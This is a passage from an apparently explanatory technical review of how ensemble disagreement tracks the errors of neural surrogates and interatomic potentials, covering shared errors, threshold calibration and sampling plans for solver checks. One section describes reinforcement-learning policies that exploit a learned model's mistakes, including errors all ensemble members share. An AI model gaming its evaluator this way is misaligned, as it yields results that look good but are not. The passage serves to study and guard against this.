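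Kurniawan and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' activation function, which flattens out for large inputs and could make all the networks insensitive to further changes. The function's outputs were at their limits for strongly compressed graphene, but also near the normal spacing, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Raising the dropout rate widened the error bars, but at 80% the networks could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

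### Why forces give a better signal than energies

*Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* used committees of eight to compare how well disagreement tracked error for energies and for forces. For 3BPA, force disagreement correlated strongly with error at both 300 and 1,200 kelvin. The energy correlation was close to zero at 300 kelvin, where the test structures resembled the training data, and moderate at 1,200 kelvin. On a set of ten small organic molecules, the energy correlation was 0.37 for separate networks and 0.29 to 0.37 for networks that shared a body.

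One likely reason is that the energy is a sum over all atoms, so a problem at one atom is hard to see in the total. Suppose a structure has 300 atoms, and the members' predictions for each atom's share of the energy vary independently by 10 meV. The total then varies by 10 × √300, or 173 meV. If one atom is in an unfamiliar position and its share varies by 100 meV, the total varies by 200 meV, only 15% more. Disagreement about the forces on that atom and its neighbours may increase much more, and a score based on the largest force disagreement will show this increase.

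Checking each atom's energy separately doesn't avoid this, because DFT gives only the total energy. Two networks can agree on the total and the forces but divide the energy between the atoms quite differently, so disagreement about one atom's share may not mean that either network is wrong.

Energies can also contain a constant offset, which does not affect forces because a force is the slope of the energy as an atom moves. In the silicon test, the committee's energies for the crystals were too high by roughly 0.115 eV per atom. An offset shared by all members does not appear in their disagreement, and one that differs between members adds disagreement that has little to do with the structure.

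Training also emphasises forces. Each structure supplies one energy but three force components per atom, and the multi-head study gave forces 100 times the weight of energies. Force errors usually matter more for molecular dynamics because forces determine how the atoms move. But comparing the stability of two crystals requires accurate energies, and low force disagreement is weak evidence of those. The correlation can also be higher for energies than for forces, as it was in the review's defect benchmark.

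The multi-head design makes committees practical for large pretrained potentials. The researchers froze the body of MACE-MP-0b, a potential trained on about 146,000 crystal structures, and trained eight new output heads on 8,000 of them. Training the heads took 37 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 2,600 processor hours for the original potential. A single pass through the network gives all eight energies, but computing the spread in the forces takes several more passes.

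Disagreement followed the force error well overall, but the heads occasionally agreed where the error was large. Before computing the correlations on new materials, the researchers removed 764 force components where the original potential's error exceeded 5 eV/Å, because these components would have dominated the result. Those are probably the most important failures for a tester, and the reported correlations do not show whether disagreement would have found them.

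The researchers also tested molecules missing from the training data. When they left out uracil, whose ring contains both carbon and nitrogen, the heads agreed too closely on its carbon atoms. These atoms probably resembled ring carbons in the training set, but no training molecule had nitrogen in a ring.

### Estimating errors without retraining copies

Retrained copies of a model disagree where the training data allow different fits. Their disagreement is not a useful guide to errors that arise because the model is too simple to fit the data, a condition called misspecification. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* that misspecification is now the main source of error for many potentials, because developers keep the models small for speed while training data are now plentiful.

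A model with one parameter, y = θx, shows the problem. Suppose the training data are y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 3 at x = 2. No value of θ fits both points. Least squares gives θ = 1.4, and every retrained copy reaches the same value, so the copies agree everywhere but are wrong at both training points.

The method of Perez and colleagues, POPS (pointwise optimal parameter sets), instead finds the parameters that reproduce each training point exactly. In the example, θ = 1 reproduces the first point and θ = 1.5 the second. At x = 3, the best fit predicts 4.2, and these two values of θ give a range from 3 to 4.5.

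A real potential has many parameters, so many settings reproduce any one training point, and POPS picks the one that fits the rest of the data best. For a linear potential, whose output is a weighted sum of known features, this setting has a simple formula:

Θᵢ = Θ* + rᵢ A⁻¹Dᵢ / (Dᵢᵀ A⁻¹ Dᵢ)

Θ* is the best overall fit, Dᵢ the features of training point i, and rᵢ the error of the best fit at that point. The matrix A describes how quickly the total squared error grows as the parameters move away from Θ*. The formula changes Θ* by the smallest amount, measured by that growth, that removes the error at point i. POPS then finds the smallest box in parameter space that contains all the resulting parameter settings and draws models from it at random. The procedure takes about twice as long as an ordinary Bayesian linear fit.

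For tungsten, Perez and colleagues computed one setting for each of 129,853 training values and drew 500 models from the box around those settings. The DFT value fell outside the range of the 500 predictions for only 2.1% of test energies and 3.3% of test forces. The range also contained the DFT stability, volume and stiffness of all 13 crystal structures they tried.

The ranges can be much wider than the errors, though. For an extra atom squeezed into the crystal, the best fit was wrong by 0.6 to 1.0 eV, but the ranges were 4.3 to 5.4 eV wide. For surface energies, the standard deviation of the 500 models was about four times the typical error. To rank structures, a tester needs ranges that widen where errors are large, and the ranges in the tungsten test often did.

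POPS addresses errors caused by a model that is too simple, and is designed for cases with far more data than parameters. The training set was deliberately very diverse, so the results do not show that the ranges would still contain the right answer for a potential trained only on liquid silicon and used on crystals. POPS also gave good results on the energies of a large pretrained network, MACE-MPA-0, but the detailed tests used the simpler linear potential.

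### Choosing a threshold

Published force thresholds range from 0.2 to 2 eV/Å, and none of these studies supports a single value for all systems. For an error limit of 100 meV/Å, Kahle and Zipoli's figures imply thresholds that differ by a factor of ten between aluminium and benzene. They recommend calibrating the threshold on validation data. A common method is to multiply the disagreement by its z-RMS on validation structures. The silicon results show that a factor measured on a liquid can fail on a crystal, so the validation structures have to come from the intended use.

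A user can justify a disagreement threshold by measuring it for a particular potential, committee and kind of simulation. The user first decides the largest force error that the simulation can tolerate, then runs the simulation with a committee of about ten models and records the largest force disagreement in each structure. Next, the user recalculates a random sample of the structures with DFT. The sample should be spread out in time, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. The user then sets the threshold so that an acceptable share of the failures, meaning structures whose force error exceeds the tolerance, lies above it.

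Suppose 20 of 400 sampled structures fail, and a threshold of 15 meV/Å catches 19 of them while flagging 30% of all structures. The recall is 95%, but with only 20 failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. The estimate is also slightly optimistic because the user chose the threshold on the same structures, so it should be checked on a second sample. If the threshold had to flag 90% of the structures to catch 19 failures, as could happen with the aluminium committee, disagreement would hardly be better than random selection and the extra models would not be worth running.

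The threshold needs to be checked again when the temperature, phase or composition changes, and simulations that contain both bulk crystal and surfaces may need a separate threshold for each. If a user has no DFT calculations from the intended conditions, high disagreement is still a reason to stop the run, but low disagreement is not evidence that the forces are accurate.

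## Failures on which every model errs the same way

Even a carefully calibrated disagreement threshold can miss every input on which all the models make the same mistake. The ensemble of Cao and Bansal barely disagreed in the slippery zone where the simulated car hit obstacles, and the silicon potentials agreed on wrong energies for crystals. Ensemble members usually share their training data, source of labels, architecture and training objective, and each of these can cause a shared error.

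### Where shared errors come from

Models trained on the same data have the same gaps, and models of similar design often extrapolate across a gap in similar ways. Users can also create such a gap. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, adapted a pretrained potential to a liquid containing choline chloride, citric acid and metal ions. The potential had been trained on solid crystals, and such potentials tend to underestimate forces and energies on unfamiliar materials. Wong and Yang generated new training structures by simulation, using two procedures. In one, they ran every simulation with the pretrained potential. In the other, they retrained the potential after each simulation and used the improved version for the next.

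With 50 new structures each, the first procedure gave an energy error of 10.2 meV per atom on independent test structures and the second gave 5.8. The force errors were about equal. The first procedure's energy error was already 10.3 with ten structures, so adding 40 more from the same biased simulations hardly changed it. Every member of an ensemble trained on those 50 structures would have the same gap.

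Training labels are another source of shared errors. Networks can copy their solver's numerical errors, and potentials can also learn the errors of DFT, which is itself an approximation. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) compared six widely used potentials with laboratory measurements of about 1,500 minerals. The four most stable potentials predicted density with average errors of up to about 10%, while practical uses tolerate 2% to 3%. The errors depended more on how well the training data represented a mineral than on the type of network. The comparison does not show how much of the error comes from DFT, because the potentials also deviate from DFT.

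An architecture that is too simple for its task can make every model err the same way. In the example of y = θx fitted to two incompatible points, every retrained copy reached the same wrong line. The training objective can also cause shared errors. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so when the position of a front is uncertain, every member smooths out the front.

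### The floor on ensemble error

The ambiguity decomposition shows that disagreement leaves out the squared error of the ensemble mean. How much of this error remains as the ensemble grows depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. Suppose each member has a root-mean-square error of e and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, measured around zero so that an offset common to all members counts towards it.

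The squared error of the mean of M members is the average of all M² products of two members' errors. M of these are a member's error times itself, with an average of e², and the other M(M − 1) have an average of ρe². Therefore

mean squared error of the ensemble mean = e² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

The second term vanishes as M grows, but the first does not, so the root-mean-square error cannot fall below e√ρ. The rest of the members' average squared error, e²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/M), is the disagreement. For members with an error of 4.7%, the formulas give:

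| Correlation between members' errors | Error of the mean of five | Error with unlimited members | Spread of five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.4% |

When the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.9, the five members lie within about 1.3% of a mean that is 4.5% wrong, and adding members cannot raise the spread above 1.5%. A tester can estimate ρ by running the solver on a random sample of inputs and correlating the members' errors. This estimate is an average over the sample, so it may hide a region where the errors are almost identical.

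An ensemble spread that is too small can still rank inputs correctly by error. If the part of the error that differs between members grows in proportion to the shared part, inputs with more disagreement will also have larger errors. This relationship has to be measured on each problem.

### A benchmark on which all architectures err alike

In *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning*, Shmalo measured both the floor and the ranking on a structural-mechanics benchmark. The surrogate receives the load on the top edge of an elastic plate at 41 points and predicts the stress on a 41 by 41 grid. The data are 40,000 finite-element solutions, half of them for testing. Five published methods had errors between 4.55% and 5.20%, and Shmalo tested whether a mixture of architectures could do better.

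The mixture included fully connected networks trained with two different objectives, a Fourier neural operator, a U-Net, a kernel method that predicts from the similarity between a new load and the training loads, and a network that corrects the kernel method's predictions. The networks' individual errors were 4.70% to 4.99%. The correlation between the errors of any two networks was 0.86 to 0.96, and between those of the kernel method and any network it was 0.79 to 0.89.

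With an error of 4.7% and a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a floor of about 4.5%. The best weighted combination reached 4.58%, and a further correction lowered it to 4.55%. The match is approximate because the benchmark uses mean error, while the formula gives root-mean-square error, which was about 7% higher for these models.

Shmalo then averaged the error fields of three members from different families to find the error they shared. This shared error contained 90% of the members' average squared error, compared with 33% for three uncorrelated members. It explains why disagreement had a correlation of only 0.08 with error. The correlation was 0.10 for an ensemble of similar architectures, so sorting inputs by disagreement would have been little better than selecting them at random. Held-out solver runs still gave a usable error bar on average. A band scaled to contain 90% of the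 errors on one set of loads contained 91.6% on another, although its width did not identify the loads with large errors.

Shmalo infers that the error the networks share is mostly error in the reference data. The shared error is concentrated at the two corners of the loaded edge, where the finite-element solution is least accurate, and its size is unrelated to the size or variability of the load. More training data hardly reduced the error of a fully connected network, which was 4.95% with 3,500 examples and 4.86% with either 8,500 or 19,000. If Shmalo is right, the networks may be closer to the true stress than the reference is, and many apparent surrogate errors are errors in the reference data.

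One difficulty with this explanation is that a deterministic solver that always uses the same mesh makes the same error whenever it receives the same load, and Patel's experiments showed that networks can learn such errors. The error would have to vary irregularly with the load for every architecture to fail to learn it. Missing information in the input could also make all the networks err the same way. If the solver used a load with detail between the 41 recorded points, no network could predict the effect of that detail. All the networks may also be poor at representing sharp peaks in stress.

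Shmalo names three tests that could settle the matter, none of which has been done: regenerating the data, refining the mesh and repeating solver runs. A useful mesh test would be to solve a few hundred of the same loads on a mesh much finer near the corners. If the change in the reference solution matches the networks' shared error, the data are at fault. If the shared error stays the same, the cause is in the surrogates or their input. Repeated runs of an identical case would show whether the solver's output varies for other reasons.

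### Potentials that agree on false instabilities

Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, examined MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet, three potentials trained on materials from much of the periodic table, and new reference calculations showed that the models were wrong. The study started from crystals at rest and considered small movements of the atoms in a chosen direction. If the energy rises, the curvature is positive and the crystal is stable in that direction. If the energy falls, the curvature is negative and the atoms will move to a different arrangement.

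For each direction, they compared the sign predicted by each potential with the sign from DFT:

| Prediction | Cases that matched DFT |
|---|---|
| Two of the three potentials predict stability | 55 of 57 |
| All three predict stability | 15 of 15 |
| Two of the three predict instability | 5 of 56 |
| All three predict instability | 5 of 14 |

Unanimous predictions of instability were more reliable than those of any single model, but still wrong more often than right. MACE was right in 11 of its 53 predictions of instability, CHGNet in 8 of 65 and M3GNet in 7 of 60. The perfect score for stability is weak evidence of skill, because most directions are stable; in the first sample, DFT found positive curvature in 41 of 42.

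Liu and colleagues took candidates from the two directions in which each potential predicted the lowest curvature. This favours directions where the potentials underestimate the curvature, so the 5 of 14 is not an estimate of how often unanimous predictions of instability are right in general. It is still relevant to searches for unstable structures, because they select directions in the same way.

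The false instabilities can lead the potentials to predict stable structures that do not exist. For a crystal of lithium, germanium and sulphur, LiGe₂S, MACE predicted two stable arrangements separated by a barrier of about 12 meV per atom. When the researchers relaxed each of them with DFT, both ended in the same arrangement. This happened with nine of the ten predicted arrangements they selected. A search for new materials that relied on these potentials would therefore report too many stable structures.

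It takes only two DFT calculations to check a predicted instability. The tester moves the atoms by a small distance h in the chosen direction, then by the same distance in the opposite direction, and computes the curvature

k = [F(−h) − F(+h)] / 2h

where F is the force along the direction. Liu and colleagues tried this on 18 new crystals with h = 0.01 Å. Of 12 predicted instabilities, nine were false, and all six predictions of stability were right. The test took 36 displaced calculations, compared with 780 for the curvature in every direction. It describes only small movements, however. In one case, a larger movement in a direction that DFT found stable led to a different stable arrangement, so they recommend also relaxing the displaced structure with DFT.

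### A bias that resampling cannot detect

The jackknife estimates a model's uncertainty by leaving out one training example at a time and measuring how far the fitted parameters move. Kermode (2026), in *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, applied it to two silicon potentials, with 223 and 5,476 adjustable coefficients. Both are linear in their coefficients, so the effect of each omission follows from a formula and no refitting is necessary. After scaling with held-out forces, the resulting intervals contained the DFT values of most of the silicon properties tested, but they failed for point defects, where an atom is missing or an extra one is squeezed in:

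| Defect | DFT formation energy (eV) | Smaller potential (eV) | Larger potential (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing atom | 3.67 | 2.79 | 3.56 |
| Extra atom, tetrahedral site | 3.91 | 2.17 | 3.31 |
| Extra atom, hexagonal site | 3.72 | 2.28 | 3.31 |
| Extra atom, dumbbell | 3.66 | 2.48 | 3.29 |

All eight predictions are too low. Every training structure with a defect came from a hot molecular dynamics simulation, so the training data contain no defects at rest. If a potential underestimates the energy of 50 hot defect structures by 0.4 eV each, leaving out one of them barely changes the fit, because the other 49 have the same bias. The jackknife uncertainty is therefore small. But averaging the 50 training errors gives −0.4 eV, which reveals the bias.

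Kermode measured the bias from the training labels and added it to the uncertainty of the defect energies without changing the potential. This brought the coverage of the intervals close to its target. Kermode devised the correction after seeing the defect results, so it still needs a test on another material. The correction also depends on knowing which training examples share a bias.

### What software engineers found

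In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After passing 200 random acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs, and the researchers compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

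Individually, the programs failed on only 0.07% of the inputs on average, and six never failed. However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same conceptual mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because the computer keeps a limited number of digits.

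Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independent work need not give independent failures. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. A randomly chosen program fails with a probability equal to the average of θ over all inputs. Two randomly chosen programs fail together with a probability equal to the average of θ², and

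average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that a random half of all programs fail on each of the most difficult 2% of inputs, and that none fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. In fact, they both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 0.5% of all inputs and 50 times as often. Adding more programs does not help, because the majority is still wrong on half of the difficult inputs. The system therefore fails on 1% of inputs, the same rate as a single program.

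For neural simulators, θ(x) is the share of trained networks whose error on input x exceeds the limit. Networks trained from different random seeds are independent draws in the sense of Eckhardt and Lee, but a steep Burgers front may be difficult for all of them.

Algirdas Avizienis, an early proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment, arguing that the students who wrote the programs had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates, and that they could find no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included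 one of the critics had also reached Knight and Leveson's conclusion, using 20 other programs.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if its programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority has also failed, because it produces no result. Joseph's distinction matters more for surrogates than it did for software, because two surrogates that fail in different ways disagree, and a tester who looks for disagreement misses only similar errors.

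The interceptor problem itself may also have raised the number of joint failures. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, points out that the program combines many conditions with a logical OR, which hides an error in one condition whenever another condition is true. Errors in different programs therefore tend to become visible on the same inputs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026). Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these 48 programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them, and this mistake occurred in all three languages.

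Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

### When different models help

Littlewood and Miller extended the Eckhardt–Lee model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to programs developed by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the shares of programs from methods A and B that fail on a given input, the probability that a random program from each method both fail is the average of θ_A · θ_B over inputs. If A programs fail only on one set of inputs and B programs fail only on a separate set, an A program and a B program never fail together. The benefit comes from the methods tending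 to fail on different inputs, which different names or programming languages do not ensure.

For surrogates, the members also have to be accurate. Shmalo derived a rule for adding a weaker model to a stronger one. If their errors are e₁ and e₂, with e₁ the smaller, a weighted average improves on the stronger model only if

ρ < e₁/e₂

Shmalo tested this on a surrogate for the light spectra recorded by OCO-2, a satellite that measures carbon dioxide. In one of its three spectral bands, networks that differed only in their seed had errors of about 16% with a correlation of about 0.97. A network of a quite different type had an error of 31% and a correlation of 0.54 with the standard network, just above the limit of 0.53. With other settings, the correlation fell to between 0.08 and 0.17, but the error rose above 140%, which lowered the limit below 0.12. None of the networks was both accurate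 and different enough to help. An inaccurate member would not help a tester either, because its mistakes would dominate the disagreement score.

Even accurate models with different designs can fail in the same way, as the three potentials did. MACE and CHGNet had learned from the same data set and M3GNet from another, but all three predicted the same false instabilities. A fourth potential, SevenNet-Omni, correctly predicted stability in the three cases on which Liu and colleagues tested it, so adding it to the committee would have exposed those errors. It is hard to know beforehand which additional model will do so. The members have to differ in whatever causes the error:

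| What the members have in common | Example | Difference that could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the training data | Silicon defects only from hot simulations | Training data from the missing region |
| A solver and its settings | Networks that copy a solver's smoothing | Data from a finer grid or another type of solver |
| An architecture | Potentials whose energies level off outside the training range | A different design with similar accuracy |
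| A training objective | Networks that predict the average outcome | A model that predicts a range of outcomes |

Adding a member with another architecture takes only another training run, but adding one trained on a second solver also takes a new data set. Some of that member's disagreement with the others will come from harmless differences between the solvers' settings, which can be large for DFT.

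The software experiments suggest that removing a common cause can help more than adding versions. In the NASA experiment, misunderstandings of the specification caused many of the common faults, and groups of three programs failed on average only four times less often than single programs. According to Bishop, the improvement was about 13-fold in a later experiment that had a better process for correcting the specification and more extensive acceptance tests. For surrogates, the equivalent is correcting the reference data or filling the gap in them, and this also makes every ensemble member more accurate.

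### Optimisers that avoid disagreement

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding good results. In the model-based version, the policy practises in a learned model of its environment, which is a kind of neural simulator. Like the planners of Tian and colleagues, the policy can exploit the model's mistakes, a danger that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A common response is to train several models and maximise

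predicted reward − κ · disagreement

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages plans whose reward looks high because of one model's mistake, but it has no effect on mistakes that all the models make. Suppose an optimiser can choose between three plans and κ is 1:

| Plan | True reward | Predicted reward | Disagreement | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate prediction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
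| B: error that differs between models | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C: error common to all models | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 1.35 |

The optimiser chooses plan B without the disagreement penalty and plan C with it. C is just as bad as B, but the models agree on it, so their disagreement gives no warning of the error. If C were not available, the optimiser with the penalty would choose plan A, which is accurate. Penalising disagreement can therefore reduce the total number of bad plans while increasing the proportion that result from shared errors.

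The experimental evidence for this effect is indirect. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system for choosing ranked lists of items that subtracts a disagreement penalty from each list's score. It acknowledges that bias common to all the models remains, and its experiments do not separate the effect of the penalty from the rest of the method. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a method for training a four-legged robot in which five predictors share one network body. Such predictors tend to disagree too little, which weakens a disagreement penalty.

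The penalty also relies on disagreement rising with error in the states a policy might reach. In an experiment on learning from expert demonstrations, *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) found that error generally rose with disagreement near the demonstrations. Farther away, the relation was weaker, and some unfamiliar states had larger errors but less disagreement than others. A policy that avoids disagreement could end up in those states.

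*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared several kinds of model on a navigation task. Agents using an ensemble collided in 36% to 40% of episodes, depending on the random seed, while those using a single recurrent model collided in 10% to 14%. The ensemble's prediction error over ten steps was about 0.90. Agents using another model, which had a higher error of 1.17, collided in only 16% of episodes in the one run reported with that error. A lower average prediction error therefore did not mean fewer collisions. The figures do not show whether the collisions happened where the ensemble members agreed.

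None of these experiments measured whether the penalty drives a policy towards shared errors. To test this, a researcher could train policies with and without the penalty, run the reference simulator on the states each one visits, and compare the squared error of the ensemble mean with the spread of the members' predictions. A tester who checks only inputs with high disagreement misses shared errors, as the policy does, and can find them only by also running the solver on inputs chosen without regard to disagreement.

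### Record-breaking weather

Forecasters can compare AI models and physics-based simulations with estimates of the actual weather. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) underestimated both how often weather records were broken and by how much. The models' errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken, and a physics-based forecast did better. The models seemed to share this error because their training data contain few or no examples beyond past records.

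Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that the comparison does not establish this. The three AI models were trained on squared error, so each predicted the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose temperatures of 38, 40, 42 and 44 degrees are equally likely and the record is 43. The best forecast by squared error is 41, even for a model that knows the record has a 25% chance of falling. If a tester looks only at days when the record fell, this forecast will always seem too low. A fair comparison has to look at the whole range of outcomes that each system predicts.

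Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, made such a comparison for heat over land in 2022. Here an ensemble is a set of possible forecasts from one system. The table shows how many of the observed heat records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made:

| Forecasting system | Records above every ensemble member |
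|---|---|
| Physics-based European ensemble | 39–45% |
| Same ensemble after statistical correction | 9–16% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% |

The physics-based ensemble had the most unanimous misses. Its spread in short forecasts was only 65% to 70% of its typical error, and the observed temperature was above all members far more often than below them. However, counting unanimous misses favours systems that predict records too often. After statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble had the fewest misses but predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. The two AI systems predicted records at close to the right frequency and did better on scores that penalise both misses and false alarms.

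Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one. The AI ensembles were better for heat and cold records in almost every comparison, but their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer. The results also depended on which data set served as the truth. When the researchers re-examined single forecasts for 2020, changing only this data set could reverse the ranking of the models. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted heat records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted extreme heat records too often. The two studies used different reference data and definitions of a record, which may explain the difference.

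Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded every value from 1979 to 2017. WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of these records may have been within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues used all years up to 2021, so their comparison better tests forecasts beyond that range.

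## Dividing solver runs between flagged and unflagged inputs

A tester ranks the pool of inputs by ensemble disagreement and runs the solver on the highest-ranked ones to find the errors that disagreement reveals, then on a random sample of the rest to find errors that the ensemble members share.

Suppose a surrogate fails on 1,000 of the 100,000 inputs in a pool, though the tester doesn't know this. The tester flags the 5,000 inputs with the highest disagreement, runs the solver on all of them and finds 600 failures. The other 400 are among the 95,000 unflagged inputs, where the failure rate is 0.42%.

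If the tester draws n unflagged inputs at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.0042)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 710 runs. With the Burgers solver, 710 runs take about six minutes, and the 5,000 flagged inputs take 43 minutes.

If the random sample reveals a failure, such as an input where the models agree to within 0.5% but are all 30% wrong, the tester can run the solver on similar inputs to see how far the problem extends. These follow-up runs must be excluded from any estimate of the failure rate, because the tester did not choose them at random.

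Without the random sample, the tester also cannot measure recall. All known failures would be flagged ones, so recall would appear to be 100% when it is really 60%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a diagnostic test looks too sensitive if only patients who test positive receive the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* suggests also examining a random sample of patients who test negative, large enough to include an adequate number of missed cases. In one of its examples, only 97 of 6,745 negative patients had the definitive examination. The recall of over 80% in the chemistry benchmark is not affected by this bias, because the solver had already run on every test input.

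### Estimating the total failure rate

To estimate the failure rate of the whole pool, the tester weights each group's rate by the group's size:

estimated failure rate = Σ (N_p / N) · (s_p / n_p)

N is the size of the pool and N_p the size of group p. The tester runs the solver on n_p inputs from that group and finds s_p failures. In the example, 710 runs on unflagged inputs find three failures on average, which gives

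0.05 × 600/5,000 + 0.95 × 3/710 = 0.6% + 0.4% = 1.0%

Three failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the unflagged group is about 80 to 1,170 failures, so the recall of the flagged set could be from 34% to 88%. Ten times as many random runs would produce about 30 failures and narrow the recall range to 51% to 69%.

If disagreement is a poor guide to error, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, for a similar method of grading AI outputs, that the score only divides the population into groups and that the estimate is valid because sampling within each group is random. The tester can also divide the unflagged inputs by another variable, such as viscosity, and sample more heavily where the ensemble members seem likely to share an error.

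Finding many failures and measuring how common they are call for different choices of input. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore scores selection methods separately on each. The table shows three ways to spend 5,710 solver runs on the example pool:

| Plan | Flagged inputs solved | Unflagged inputs solved | Failures found on average | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
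|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the whole pool | about 290 | about 5,420 | 57 | 0.13 points |
| All flagged inputs and 710 others | 5,000 | 710 | 603 | 0.23 points |
| Division that gives the most precise estimate | 1,200 | 4,510 | 163 | 0.10 points |

Solving every flagged input finds about ten times as many failures as choosing inputs at random, but measures the failure rate less precisely. For the most precise estimate, the number of runs in each group should be proportional to N_p √(θ_p(1 − θ_p)), where N_p is the number of inputs in the group and θ_p is its failure rate. This puts about four fifths of the runs on unflagged inputs, because there are far more of them. The tester doesn't know θ_p beforehand and has to estimate it from a small trial sample.

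### What a sample without failures shows

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of them fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

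If none of the 710 runs reveals a failure, the bound is 0.42%, so as many as 400 of the 95,000 unflagged inputs could still be failures. Ruling out more than ten failures would take roughly 25,000 runs with no failures. A sample without failures is therefore good evidence that shared errors are not widespread, but weak evidence that there are none.

The tester should fix the sample size in advance, because stopping at the first failure overestimates the failure rate on average. The estimate applies only to the version of the surrogate that was tested. If the builder adds the sampled inputs to the training data, the next version will probably do unusually well on them, so it needs a new sample.

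### Inputs chosen by an optimiser

The 3/n bound applies to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. It does not cover inputs chosen by an optimiser, which tends to select those where the surrogate's errors make the result look good.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, work out how much difference this can make. Suppose a surrogate overrates a fraction p of candidates by more than the user can tolerate. If an optimiser draws N candidates and keeps the one with the best prediction, the probability that it keeps an overrated one can be as high as

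1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This is the chance that at least one of the N candidates is overrated, and in the worst case, such a candidate always has the best prediction. If all the failures in the example are overrated candidates, the unflagged failure rate of 0.42% can reach 34% for the best of 100 unflagged candidates and more than 98% for the best of 1,000.

The real rate can be anywhere below this limit. Ma and Zhao tested surrogates that predict how well a machine-learning model will perform with given training settings, because they could run every setting to get the true result. Two linear surrogates built by the same recipe overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, one never led to an overrated pick and the other always did. Testing on random candidates could not show this difference, because it depends on whether the errors fall on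 the candidates with the best predictions.

Ma and Zhao recommend testing the optimiser's choices directly. The tester runs the whole selection many times on fresh candidates and checks each winner with the solver. About 300 winners without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate of future winners. To get the same guarantee for the best of 100 by testing random candidates, the tester would have to show that their failure rate p is at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 solver runs without a failure. The tester has to repeat the test whenever the surrogate, the optimiser or the source of candidates changes.

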